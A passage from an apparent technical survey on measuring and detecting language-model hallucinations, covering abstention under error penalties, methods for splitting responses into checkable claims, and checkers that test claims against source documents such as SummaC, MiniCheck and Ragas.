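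The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar shortfall in Gemma 27B, a smaller model, which changed how often it abstained when the prompt stated a threshold but gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have. Stating a rule therefore helps to measure overconfidence, but models may need training under such rules before they follow them well.

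### How far the theorems reach

The theorem about once-seen facts assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, that there is only one way to write that answer, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when the last two assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them. A user who asks mostly about celebrities should see fewer errors than the theorem's lower bound, and one who asks about people known only from an obituary should see more.

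Kalai and Vempala's earlier result needs a further assumption about how evenly probability is spread over unseen facts. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without it, the error term grows with the size of the training corpus until the bound is too weak to rule anything out. The paper also separates whether a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from how often it must do so. The rate matters more for deciding how much checking a response needs, and it depends most on these assumptions.

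*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a model can learn a popular misconception from its training text and repeat it with high confidence. A penalty for errors would not prevent this, because the model isn't guessing and its confidence would be above the threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge errors of this kind but leave them out of their formal analysis.

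The theorems set a minimum hallucination rate only for models with a small δ, which in practice means pretrained models. A common misunderstanding is that they make hallucination inevitable for every model, and Live Science calls it "mathematically inevitable". Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because "I don't know" would appear far more often in its answers than in ordinary text. Post-training can move a model in the same direction.

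*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof defines a hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer, so an abstention would presumably count. If a hallucination is instead defined as a falsehood presented as fact, a model can avoid it by abstaining.

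A model that can search for a birthday doesn't need to have seen it in training, so the argument about facts seen only once is much weaker. But some searches find nothing, sometimes because the fact was never published, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess in those cases. Search also doesn't help with mistakes such as miscounting letters.

### Whether users want more abstention

The Live Science article raises the commercial objection that many users would leave if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. It calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the paper, but Kalai and colleagues don't estimate how many real queries concern facts that a model can't know. The article also has no data on chatbot users and relies instead on an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements.

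The objection still has some merit, since people in the trust experiments trusted hesitant answers less, even though well-placed doubt helped them judge the answers. But instead of guessing confidently or refusing to answer, a model can say that Kalai's birthday is in the autumn without naming a day, or ask the user for more context.

Choosing the confidence threshold is a harder problem. An invented expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly would have to infer the right one in ordinary use.

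Abstention can also cost money. The consistency check in the Nature experiment required two answers and a judgment for every question. Live Science argues that such costs would be prohibitive for a free consumer service that has to reply instantly, but worth paying in medical diagnosis or financial trading, where a wrong answer can cost far more than the extra computing.

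## Breaking a response into claims that can be checked

Before a checker can judge a response, a program has to split it into claims, and the way it does so affects the verdicts.

### FActScore

Checking long responses claim by claim became standard after *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scored biographies written by three commercial systems: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. The researchers chose 183 people, from the very famous to the very obscure, and gave each system the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name. They used biographies because these consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and they checked the claims against English Wikipedia, where all 183 people had a page.

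InstructGPT first split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the split. Hired fact-checkers then compared every fact with Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. This work cost about $4 per biography. When two people labeled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which system wrote it. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

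Each biography's score is its factual precision, here the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. A system's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't lower it.

| System | Prompts answered | Facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| Perplexity | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

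Facts were often labeled irrelevant because they elaborated on an unsupported one. For example, one biography said that Ylona Garcia had appeared in a particular television show. Wikipedia did not confirm her appearance, so the further statement that it was a television show became irrelevant. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant facts count as unsupported, so one mistake could lower a score several times.

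ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known, which fits the argument that models guess about facts they have rarely seen. All three systems also made more errors later in a biography than at the start. But some unsupported facts were true. When the researchers searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people, they found support for three.

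Min and colleagues then automated the method. Their program retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether each atomic fact is true or false. They report that its scores come within 2 percentage points of the human ones, but no single version was that close for all three systems. The best version built on LLaMA, an open model, was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for Perplexity. A version built on ChatGPT was off by 0.8 points for Perplexity, but by 6.8 for the biographies ChatGPT itself wrote.

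A total can also be nearly correct when many individual verdicts are wrong, because false alarms and missed errors cancel out. The researchers scored the individual verdicts with F1, which combines the share of flagged facts that were really unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that the program flagged. On ChatGPT's biographies, the LLaMA version's total was much closer to the human score than the ChatGPT version's, but its F1 was lower, at 70.5 out of 100 against 80.2. A program can therefore be good enough to rank models but still too unreliable to show a reader which statement to distrust.

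The researchers used the program to score 6,500 biographies written by twelve models and by people. Scoring them by hand would have cost $26,000. Those models are obsolete, but researchers still use the method. Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran an open-source version, described in *OpenFActScore* (2025), in their 2026 study of scientific text.

### From a paragraph to eight claims

Later methods add steps before and after the split. Claimify, which two Microsoft researchers introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, is a good guide to the procedure. Suppose a model gives this response to a question about Marie Curie:

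> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel and the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering polonium and radium. She was the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne and died in 1936.

The first step is to select what can be checked. Claimify gives a language model one sentence at a time, along with the question and some of the surrounding sentences, and asks whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. All three sentences about Curie do. If a sentence mixes fact and opinion, the model keeps only the factual part. For example, it cut "mind blowing" from a sentence about a neutron star's rotation but kept "600 rotations per second".

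Next, the model resolves ambiguity. "She" clearly refers to Marie Curie. The phrase "for discovering polonium and radium" is harder because it could grammatically give the reason for both prizes. Claimify's test is whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, and most readers would attach the phrase to the chemistry prize alone. Choosing the other reading would produce the false claim that Curie won the physics prize for discovering the two elements. The checker would then count this as an error in the response, although the extractor, the model that writes the claims, introduced it.

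The model can then split the sentences (decomposition) and rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text (decontextualization). Claimify does both at once. It puts words that it inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reader can see what it added. The Curie response needs little more than her name in place of the pronoun:

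1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
4. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel.
5. Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
6. Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering polonium and radium.
7. Marie Curie was the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne.
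8. Marie Curie died in 1936.

The last step is to confirm that the response entails each claim. This step doesn't yet test whether the claims are true, so claim 8 passes even though its year is wrong. "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1936" would fail, because the response doesn't mention where she died. It also helps to check that the claims together cover everything in the response. *WiCE* (2023) used human annotators for both checks. *DecMetrics* (2025) automates the coverage check by joining the claims together and estimating the probability that they entail the original text.

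Given good evidence, the checker should mark the first seven of the eight claims as supported and the last as contradicted, because Curie died in 1934. An editor then only needs to change one digit.

### How large a claim should be

There are other reasonable ways to split the response besides this list of eight. Claim 4 implies claim 3, and claim 6 implies claim 5, so if Curie had never won the chemistry prize, one mistake would make two claims false. Merging each pair would remove the overlap, but then naming a wrong co-winner would make the whole claim about the physics prize false.

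Splitting also has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim per state. These can be broken down further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". The annotators who corrected FActScore's machine-generated facts merged them in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%, so the facts were more often too small than too large.

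Different methods of splitting a response into claims can produce quite different numbers of claims for the same kind of text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites results from *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. Scores based on different methods are therefore hard to compare.

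Gunjal and Durrett argue that very small claims can lose the context that identifies their subject. In their example, a response about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim contains only her name, a page about a different Ann Jansson could seem to confirm it. A "molecular" fact adds just enough detail, such as "the Swedish footballer", to identify the right person.

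One proposal sets two criteria for rewriting a claim so that it can be checked on its own. First, the claim must mean the same thing alone as it did in the response. Second, among the versions that do, the best is the one that the most documents fully support. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957" identifies her precisely, but many pages that could confirm a statement about her won't give her birthday, so they wouldn't fully support a claim that includes it.

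To produce such claims, GPT-4 Turbo first uses its training knowledge to identify whether several people share the name and what kind of detail would tell them apart. It then takes that detail from the response and adds it to the claim. The researchers tested the method on 726 claims from biographies of people who share names. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a page about the right person.

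| Form of claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Simple request to add context | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

Context helped, but the checker still misjudged most of the unsupported claims. These names were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary text should cause fewer mix-ups. The simple request gave the highest overall accuracy but often added unnecessary detail. The researchers examined 25 claims from each method and found excess detail in 56% of the simple rewrites and 24% of the molecular ones.

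Excess detail can make a correct claim fail verification. In a separate experiment, the researchers generated evidence that supported a claim but omitted a detail that the rewriting had added. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about a "compilation album", which the evidence no longer fully supported. Between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewrites had this problem, depending on how strictly the prompt limited additions. Similarly, if an extractor rewrote claim 1 as "Marie Curie, who died in 1936, was born in Warsaw", the correct birthplace would fail because of the wrong death year.

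Another option is to leave the claims small and restore the context when judging the evidence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) does this by comparing the evidence retrieved for each part with the full original claim.

### Which statements to leave out

FActScore's splitter extracts everything, which works for biographies but not for text that includes advice, opinions or fiction. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports the same problem in SAFE, a later method that reuses most of FActScore's prompt. SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" from ordinary text.

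VeriScore instead extracts only verifiable claims. Each describes one event or state, with whatever details of time, place or identity a reader needs. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" therefore stays a single claim. The extractor receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns. In GPT-4's responses, it found about 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of nonfiction books but only 0.03 in short stories, which suggests that it distinguishes factual writing from fiction.

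Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. But they were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. The comparison doesn't show that VeriScore's claims lead to better verdicts.

Claimify is also strict about ambiguity. The sentence "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and ..." could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, Claimify uses the second reading. If the companies are only described as "environmental pioneers", Claimify discards the whole sentence. It does so even if part of the sentence is clear, so a false statement in that part would go unchecked.

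*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* compares Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a method that splits and decontextualizes in a single prompt. All four used the same GPT-4o model on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot.

| Method | Claims that the text entails | Verifiable content covered | Unverifiable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
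| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore is the most selective of the four, but it misses almost half of the verifiable content. For a user who wants to find every error, that loss matters more than a few opinions among the claims. Claimify has the best balance, but its designers ran the comparison, and before measuring coverage they removed the sentences that Claimify had rejected as ambiguous. Those sentences and malformed ones made up 9% of the total, so the effect on the figures is probably small.

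VeriScore remains in use with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues used its extractor for both of their factuality scores. A stronger model may miss fewer claims, so the coverage figure from GPT-4o may not apply to these versions.

### Keeping the extractor from correcting mistakes

If the extractor is a language model, it may have learned that Curie died in 1934, and it could replace the false date with that year in claim 8 without being asked. The checker would then mark the claim as supported, and the false date would remain in the response as if it had been verified.

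To prevent such silent repairs, the HallDetect method in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) has the extractor copy claims word for word. But a copied claim keeps its pronouns, so a claim like "She died in 1936" doesn't identify who died and can appear to contradict a source that actually supports it. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe pronouns separated from the names they refer to as the main bottleneck in their system.

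As a compromise, the extraction prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) tells the model to replace pronouns with names but otherwise to use the paragraph's own words where possible, and to leave factual errors as they are. The last step of the procedure also helps catch facts changed during extraction, because a response with the year 1936 doesn't entail a claim with the year 1934. A program can also check that every number in a claim appears in the response.

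### How a split goes wrong

Most extraction faults are easy to miss because the resulting claims look reasonable. The table shows how five of these faults could affect the Curie response.

| Fault | Faulty claims | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Lost qualifier | Marie Curie taught at the Sorbonne. | True, but the claim to be the first woman goes unchecked. |
| Dangling pronoun | She died in 1936. | Evidence about any woman who died that year could match. |
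| Duplicates | Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize. Marie Curie was a Nobel laureate. | Extra true claims can inflate the score. |
| Invented claim | Marie Curie won the 1903 physics prize for discovering radium. | False, but not in the response. |
| Lost relation | Marie Curie won the 1911 chemistry prize. Marie Curie discovered radium. | Both are true, but neither gives the reason for the prize. |

A qualifier can be as small as the name of the person who holds a view. In one example from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, a sentence about Einstein's recognition that light travels at a constant speed became a statement about light that left out Einstein. In another, a podcast summary mentions John Smith's support for government regulations in a discussion of electric cars, but the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", with no mention of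 electric cars. A checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI or health care and wrongly reject the claim.

The researchers measured how often missing context matters by checking each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. The two verdicts differed for about 12% to 13% of claims with every method, though some of these differences may arise because a longer claim also produces different search results. In another 7% to 10% of cases, both versions passed, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the longer one. For example, a page about a building architect named John Miller could seem to confirm that "Miller has been described as an architect", although the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies.

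FActScore's claims often contained pronouns with no clear referent. Song and colleagues cite "His notable film credits include The Game", which came from a biography of Lanny Flaherty but doesn't name him. They also show SAFE splitting one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The quality of the claims also depends on the extraction model. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) first tried Llama 3.3-70B as a splitter but switched to GPT-4 because Llama's claims were wordier and more often duplicated.

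Invented claims may be true, which makes them harder to notice. *MixGR* (2024) describes a splitter that was given a question about what bigger ocean waves cause more of. It answered the question instead of splitting it, producing the claim that bigger waves cause more erosion. Other invented claims come from faulty inference. A Copilot answer said that the Eiffel Tower was the centerpiece of the 1889 World's Fair and that some critics disliked it, and an extractor turned this into a claim about critics who were present at the fair.

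Relations between facts are the hardest to preserve. One extractor turned a sentence about gene therapy into six claims, including that it aims to treat genetic diseases, that it delivers corrected versions of faulty genes, and that it targets affected cells or tissues. The claims left out that gene therapy treats the diseases by delivering the genes to those cells. The language model that graded coverage still marked the full statement as covered, so an automatic coverage test can overlook a missing relation. *TRUST Agents* (2026) tries to preserve relations by recording a logical formula and any causal links alongside the claims. If the split doesn't produce a valid result, the system checks the original as one unit.

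### When splitting improves the verdicts

Splitting a long statement should help most when most of it is true. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that if the evidence strongly supports two parts of a statement and contradicts the third, a checker that judges all three at once may accept the whole statement. It proposes judging each part separately and rejecting the statement if the evidence refutes any part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its own system sometimes made the same mistake, leaving complex statements whole and accepting them on partial evidence.

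Some experiments show large gains from splitting. In *QuanTemp* (2024), it improved the verification of numerical claims by 31.6% on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the different verdicts. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks text against images, video and audio, and its macro-F1 fell by 6.6 to 7.9 points without the splitting step.

But splitting doesn't reliably help. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change when GPT-4 was the checker and mixed results for smaller, specialized checkers. Each statement produced two to four atomic facts, which multiplied the time and cost of checking by the same amount. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made the verification of numerical claims worse, although it had helped with such claims in *QuanTemp*. Some of the smaller questions were about side issues and distracted the model from the main point. The model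 was also attempting each claim several times, which already led it to consider different aspects.

Differences in the evidence supplied with each claim explain part of the disagreement. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compares giving each smaller claim its own evidence with repeating the evidence for the whole statement. On the PHEMEPlus dataset, giving each claim its own evidence raised F1 by 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeating the same evidence made almost no difference. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting without claim-specific evidence lowered macro-F1 by 0.0672. A system that splits a response but searches only once for the whole text may therefore do the extra work of splitting without getting the benefit.

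More claims also mean more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, its mistakes are independent, and one flag is enough to reject a response. A response with eight supported claims would then pass only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Better evidence for each claim can outweigh this effect, but splitting a response further without better evidence makes false alarms more likely.

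In the research it surveyed, *SoK* found no criterion that guarantees splitting a sentence into claims preserves its truth. It is therefore safest to keep the original sentence beside its claims, so that a reviewer can see whether an error came from the response or the split.

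## Checking claims against a supplied document

Sometimes the evidence comes with the task, as when a user asks for a summary of a contract, or when a company's chatbot answers from passages it finds in the company's manuals (called retrieval-augmented generation). The checker then doesn't have to search for evidence and only judges whether the supplied text supports each claim, so the check measures faithfulness rather than factuality.

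### Why word overlap misses wrong numbers and names

ROUGE, the usual word-overlap score for summaries, barely drops when a summary contains a small but important error. Suppose the reference summary contains the sentence "The company reported revenue of $2.1 billion in the second quarter". If a program writes $1.2 billion instead, ten of the eleven words still match. The correct paraphrase "Sales came to $2.1 billion" has only two matching words out of five.

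Adding a single "not" can likewise reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly all its words in place, as Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) point out in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. ROUGE also needs a reference summary, and nobody has written one for a chatbot's answer to a new question.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

Wang and colleagues proposed QAGS, a method that needs only the source and the summary. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a model writes questions to which they are the answers. Another model then answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average similarity between the paired answers, usually over 20 questions.

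One article describes a knife attack by Usman Khan at Fishmongers' Hall in London. A computer-generated summary of it wrongly named the attacker as Faisal Khan and placed the attack in a Cambridge University building. QAGS generated questions about the attacker's name and the location, found different answers in the two texts, and lowered the summary's score. An editor can also use the mismatched answers to see which words to change.

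QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The best word-overlap score had a correlation of 0.30, and the version of ROUGE that counts pairs of words had 0.18. On one-sentence summaries that reworded their articles more heavily, the correlation for QAGS was only 0.17, slightly above ROUGE's best result of 0.13.

Many of QAGS's failures came from the model that answered the questions. In a sample of 400 questions, it answered about a third incorrectly when using the article. In another 8% of cases, the answers from the article and the summary were both right but worded differently. When asked where some mummified birds were found, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary, and QAGS counted this as a conflict. Today's models would make fewer such mistakes, but questions built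 around names and noun phrases will still tend to miss an error in a verb or a causal link.

### Finding the best supporting sentence

Entailment models offer a more direct check, but early attempts to use them on summaries failed. One model reached 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to the amount of text, because the models had learned from pairs of single sentences but researchers were giving them whole documents. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a summary whose last sentence had no support.

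SummaC instead compares every sentence in the summary with every sentence in the source. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
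| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The score is the average of the bottom row, 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, it would be 0.985. The average becomes less useful as summaries get longer, because one unsupported sentence among twenty would lower it only to about 0.94. A reader who wants to find the error should also look at the lowest value.

Relying on the highest value in each column is risky because a long source gives the model many chances to assign one high score by mistake. Laban and colleagues therefore trained another version that uses all the scores in a column. It did better on six datasets, with a balanced accuracy of 74.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful texts that a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags, so guessing gives 50%. On later data, in the 2024 tests reported in *MiniCheck*, this version scored 62.1%, below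 the simple version's 67.9%.

SummaC also has trouble when no single sentence contains all the evidence. If one sentence gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and another gives 1940 for a tunnel, neither alone entails that the bridge is older.

### Training a checker to combine sentences

Larger pieces of text reduce that problem. AlignScore, a checker from 2023, cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), as *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains. Two sentences can then jointly support a claim if they fall in the same chunk. The checker scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages them. Its training data come from seven language tasks, including question answering and paraphrase recognition.

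A checker also has to learn to use both sentences. *MiniCheck* gives an example from an interview about what airlines can control. According to a summary, experts dispute that weather and labor problems are beyond the airlines' control. In the interview, the expert disputes this for labor but accepts it for weather. To notice the error, a checker must compare each part of the claim with remarks by two speakers.

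Human-labeled examples of real errors like these are scarce, so the researchers had GPT-4 write artificial ones. GPT-3.5 first splits a human-written claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together, such as the opening years of the bridge and the tunnel. It then writes a document that contains all these sentences and supports the claim. Finally, it rewrites the document without one of the sentences. If the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the claim and the new document together become an example of an unsupported claim.

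The same claim therefore appears with two nearly identical documents and opposite labels. To get both right, a model has to check whether the document includes the tunnel's date, because shared words or a familiar topic can't distinguish the two cases.

Another set of examples starts from real documents, so that the training text isn't all artificial. GPT-4 summarizes part of a document in one sentence, and the program then deletes the document's sentences one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 judges whether the remaining text still supports the summary. The two procedures yielded 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset.

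They tested the resulting checkers on about 13,000 claims from ten datasets with human labels:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, best version | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |

In 2024, MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4's average score at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the table doesn't show that a small checker equals the best model available now. Scores also varied widely between datasets. Both models scored about 59% on expert questions from one dataset, while on another MiniCheck scored 86% and GPT-4 scored 88%.

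MiniCheck returns a score without an explanation, so a reviewer still has to find the faulty words. Its designers trained it only in English and did not test it on evidence scattered across a long document.

Vectara, a company that builds retrieval systems, offers a similar small checker called HHEM. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) found that HHEM judged 76.9% of short answers correctly but only 55.8% of summaries. It caught just 32% of the hallucinated summaries. They had scored each summary as a whole, and the correct sentences kept that score high.

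They then cut the summaries into segments, retrieved matching text for each segment and flagged a summary if any segment scored low. This raised the share of hallucinations caught to 54% but lowered the share of faithful summaries that passed from 79% to 69%. It also removed most of HHEM's speed advantage, since retrieval for the segments took about 8 hours, whereas HHEM alone finished in 10 minutes.

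### Prompting a language model to judge

A general-purpose language model can judge claims without any special training. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, describe a toolkit that does this for answers written from retrieved passages. One prompt asks the model to turn the answer into short statements. Another asks whether the passages support each statement, with a brief explanation before each yes or no. The faithfulness score is

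F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the model judged to be supported. This is factual precision with the passages as the only evidence.

Es and colleagues tested the Ragas faithfulness score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, annotators chose the more faithful of two answers, and the score matched their choice 95% of the time. Ratings from a prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 10 matched only 72% of the time. The task was fairly easy, though, because one answer in each pair came from a model that had the page and the other from a model that didn't, and the pages covered events after the model's training data ended.

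George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, also check claims separately but combine them differently. Their judge gives each claim a probability of being correct, and they multiply the probabilities:

P(summary) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

They flag the summary as hallucinated if the product is too low. (The paper has "greater than a threshold", evidently a slip.) Multiplying assumes that errors in different claims are independent, but they often aren't, since one wrong identity can make several later claims false.

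The two formulas can rank the same responses in opposite orders. Suppose a judge checks the eight-claim response about Marie Curie against a short biography. It gives each of the seven correct claims a probability of 0.98 and the wrong year of death 0.02. A shorter response claims only that Curie was born in Warsaw and that she moved to Paris to study. The judge gives the first claim 0.98 and the second 0.45, because the biography mentions her studies at the Sorbonne but not the move. The Ragas score counts a claim as supported if its probability is above 0.5.

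| Response | Ragas faithfulness | Factored Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Eight claims, one clearly wrong | 7/8 ≈ 0.88 | 0.98⁷ × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 |
| Two claims, one doubtful | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.98 × 0.45 ≈ 0.44 |

Ragas scores the long response higher because most of it is supported, while Factored Verification scores the short one higher because it is more likely to contain no errors. Factored Verification multiplies the claims' probabilities of being correct, so its score falls as responses get longer. Fifty claims that each have a 98% chance of being correct score only 0.36, so a threshold that suits a paragraph will reject most long reports.

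George and Stuhlmüller tested their method on HaluEval, a set of documents, each with one faithful summary and one containing a subtle hallucination. ChatGPT's accuracy was 61.2% when the prompt asked it to reason about the whole summary and 71.2% when it checked claims separately. GPT-4 improved only from 75.5% to 76.2%. The wording of the prompt mattered far more. With a prompt from HaluEval's creators that didn't ask for reasoning, GPT-4 was right only 30.9% of the time, well below chance. Anyone who changes a judge's prompt should therefore test the judge again.

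They also used GPT-4 to check summaries of scientific abstracts, and inspected about 100 of its verdicts. They agreed with all of its "supported" verdicts but only 66% of its "unsupported" ones, so about a third of its flags were false alarms. Some of the correct flags caught errors that the researchers thought they would have missed. For example, one summary stated that certain family doctors had secured shorter waiting times for their patients, but the abstract stated only that the study investigated whether they had.

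### Small checkers and prompted judges in recent tests

Newer studies give mixed evidence on whether a small entailment model or a prompted language model is the better judge. SciHal 2025 was a contest in checking claims from an AI research assistant against scientific abstracts. The organizers used a language model to alter three quarters of the claims, mostly to introduce errors. With help from a language model, experts labeled each claim as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable.

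*Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's winning entry. It used a majority vote of three small entailment models trained on the contest's examples, and its F1 score was 0.60. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which are many times larger, scored 0.49 and 0.43 with only a prompt. When the prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim first, its score fell to 0.44. The model rejected whole claims over small details that the experts had let pass.

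The small models' lead may not carry over to other documents. The test contained only claims on which an expert and a language model had initially disagreed, which probably made it especially hard for language models. Schopf and colleagues also found nearly identical claims with different labels. A model trained on the contest's data can learn the annotators' labeling habits, while a prompted model has only the written definitions.

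HallDetect, the 2026 method that copies claims word for word, also leaves the judging to a small entailment model. Oukelmoun and colleagues divide the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which makes up to 31 pieces of different sizes. For each claim c, the score is

score(c) = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

where each probability can come from a different piece. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole response. Otherwise it combines the scores with a geometric mean, which a single weak claim can pull down sharply.

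On news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the hallucinated ones, depending on the language model that extracted the claims. The same entailment model caught only 52% when given the whole article and summary at once. But HallDetect also raised more false alarms. Between 58% and 64% of its flags were correct, compared with 83% for the whole-article check. On summaries of dialogue, at best 22% of its flags were correct. One likely reason is that each claim is compared with up to 31 pieces, and a single mistaken contradiction is enough to flag the whole response.

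HallDetect's scores on news summaries varied less than those of prompted judges, whose F1 ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. But those judges were 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on a home graphics card. Oukelmoun and colleagues don't claim to beat full-size models, and they say the next experiment should be a comparison with MiniCheck.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) gives further reason to be careful with very small judges. Cherif compared six detection methods on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using the same discrimination score as in the experiments on trust, where 0.5 is chance. Asking a model to rate its own claims did best, at 0.688, followed by comparing five answers to the same question, at 0.638. A separate judge model gave almost every answer the same score, and its scores were slightly higher for correct answers than for hallucinated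 ones, when they should have been lower.

Cherif reversed the scores of this judge and two other methods before comparing them. Someone checking new answers wouldn't know to do that without labeled examples. The questions came from general knowledge and science tests, and most had no source document, so the study is better evidence about small judges than about document checking.

### Hard cases and leaderboards

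Average accuracy depends heavily on how many obvious errors a test contains. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves most of them out. The researchers ran five detectors over summaries by ten language models and kept the source passages whose summaries the detectors disagreed about most. Annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then labeled 660 summaries.

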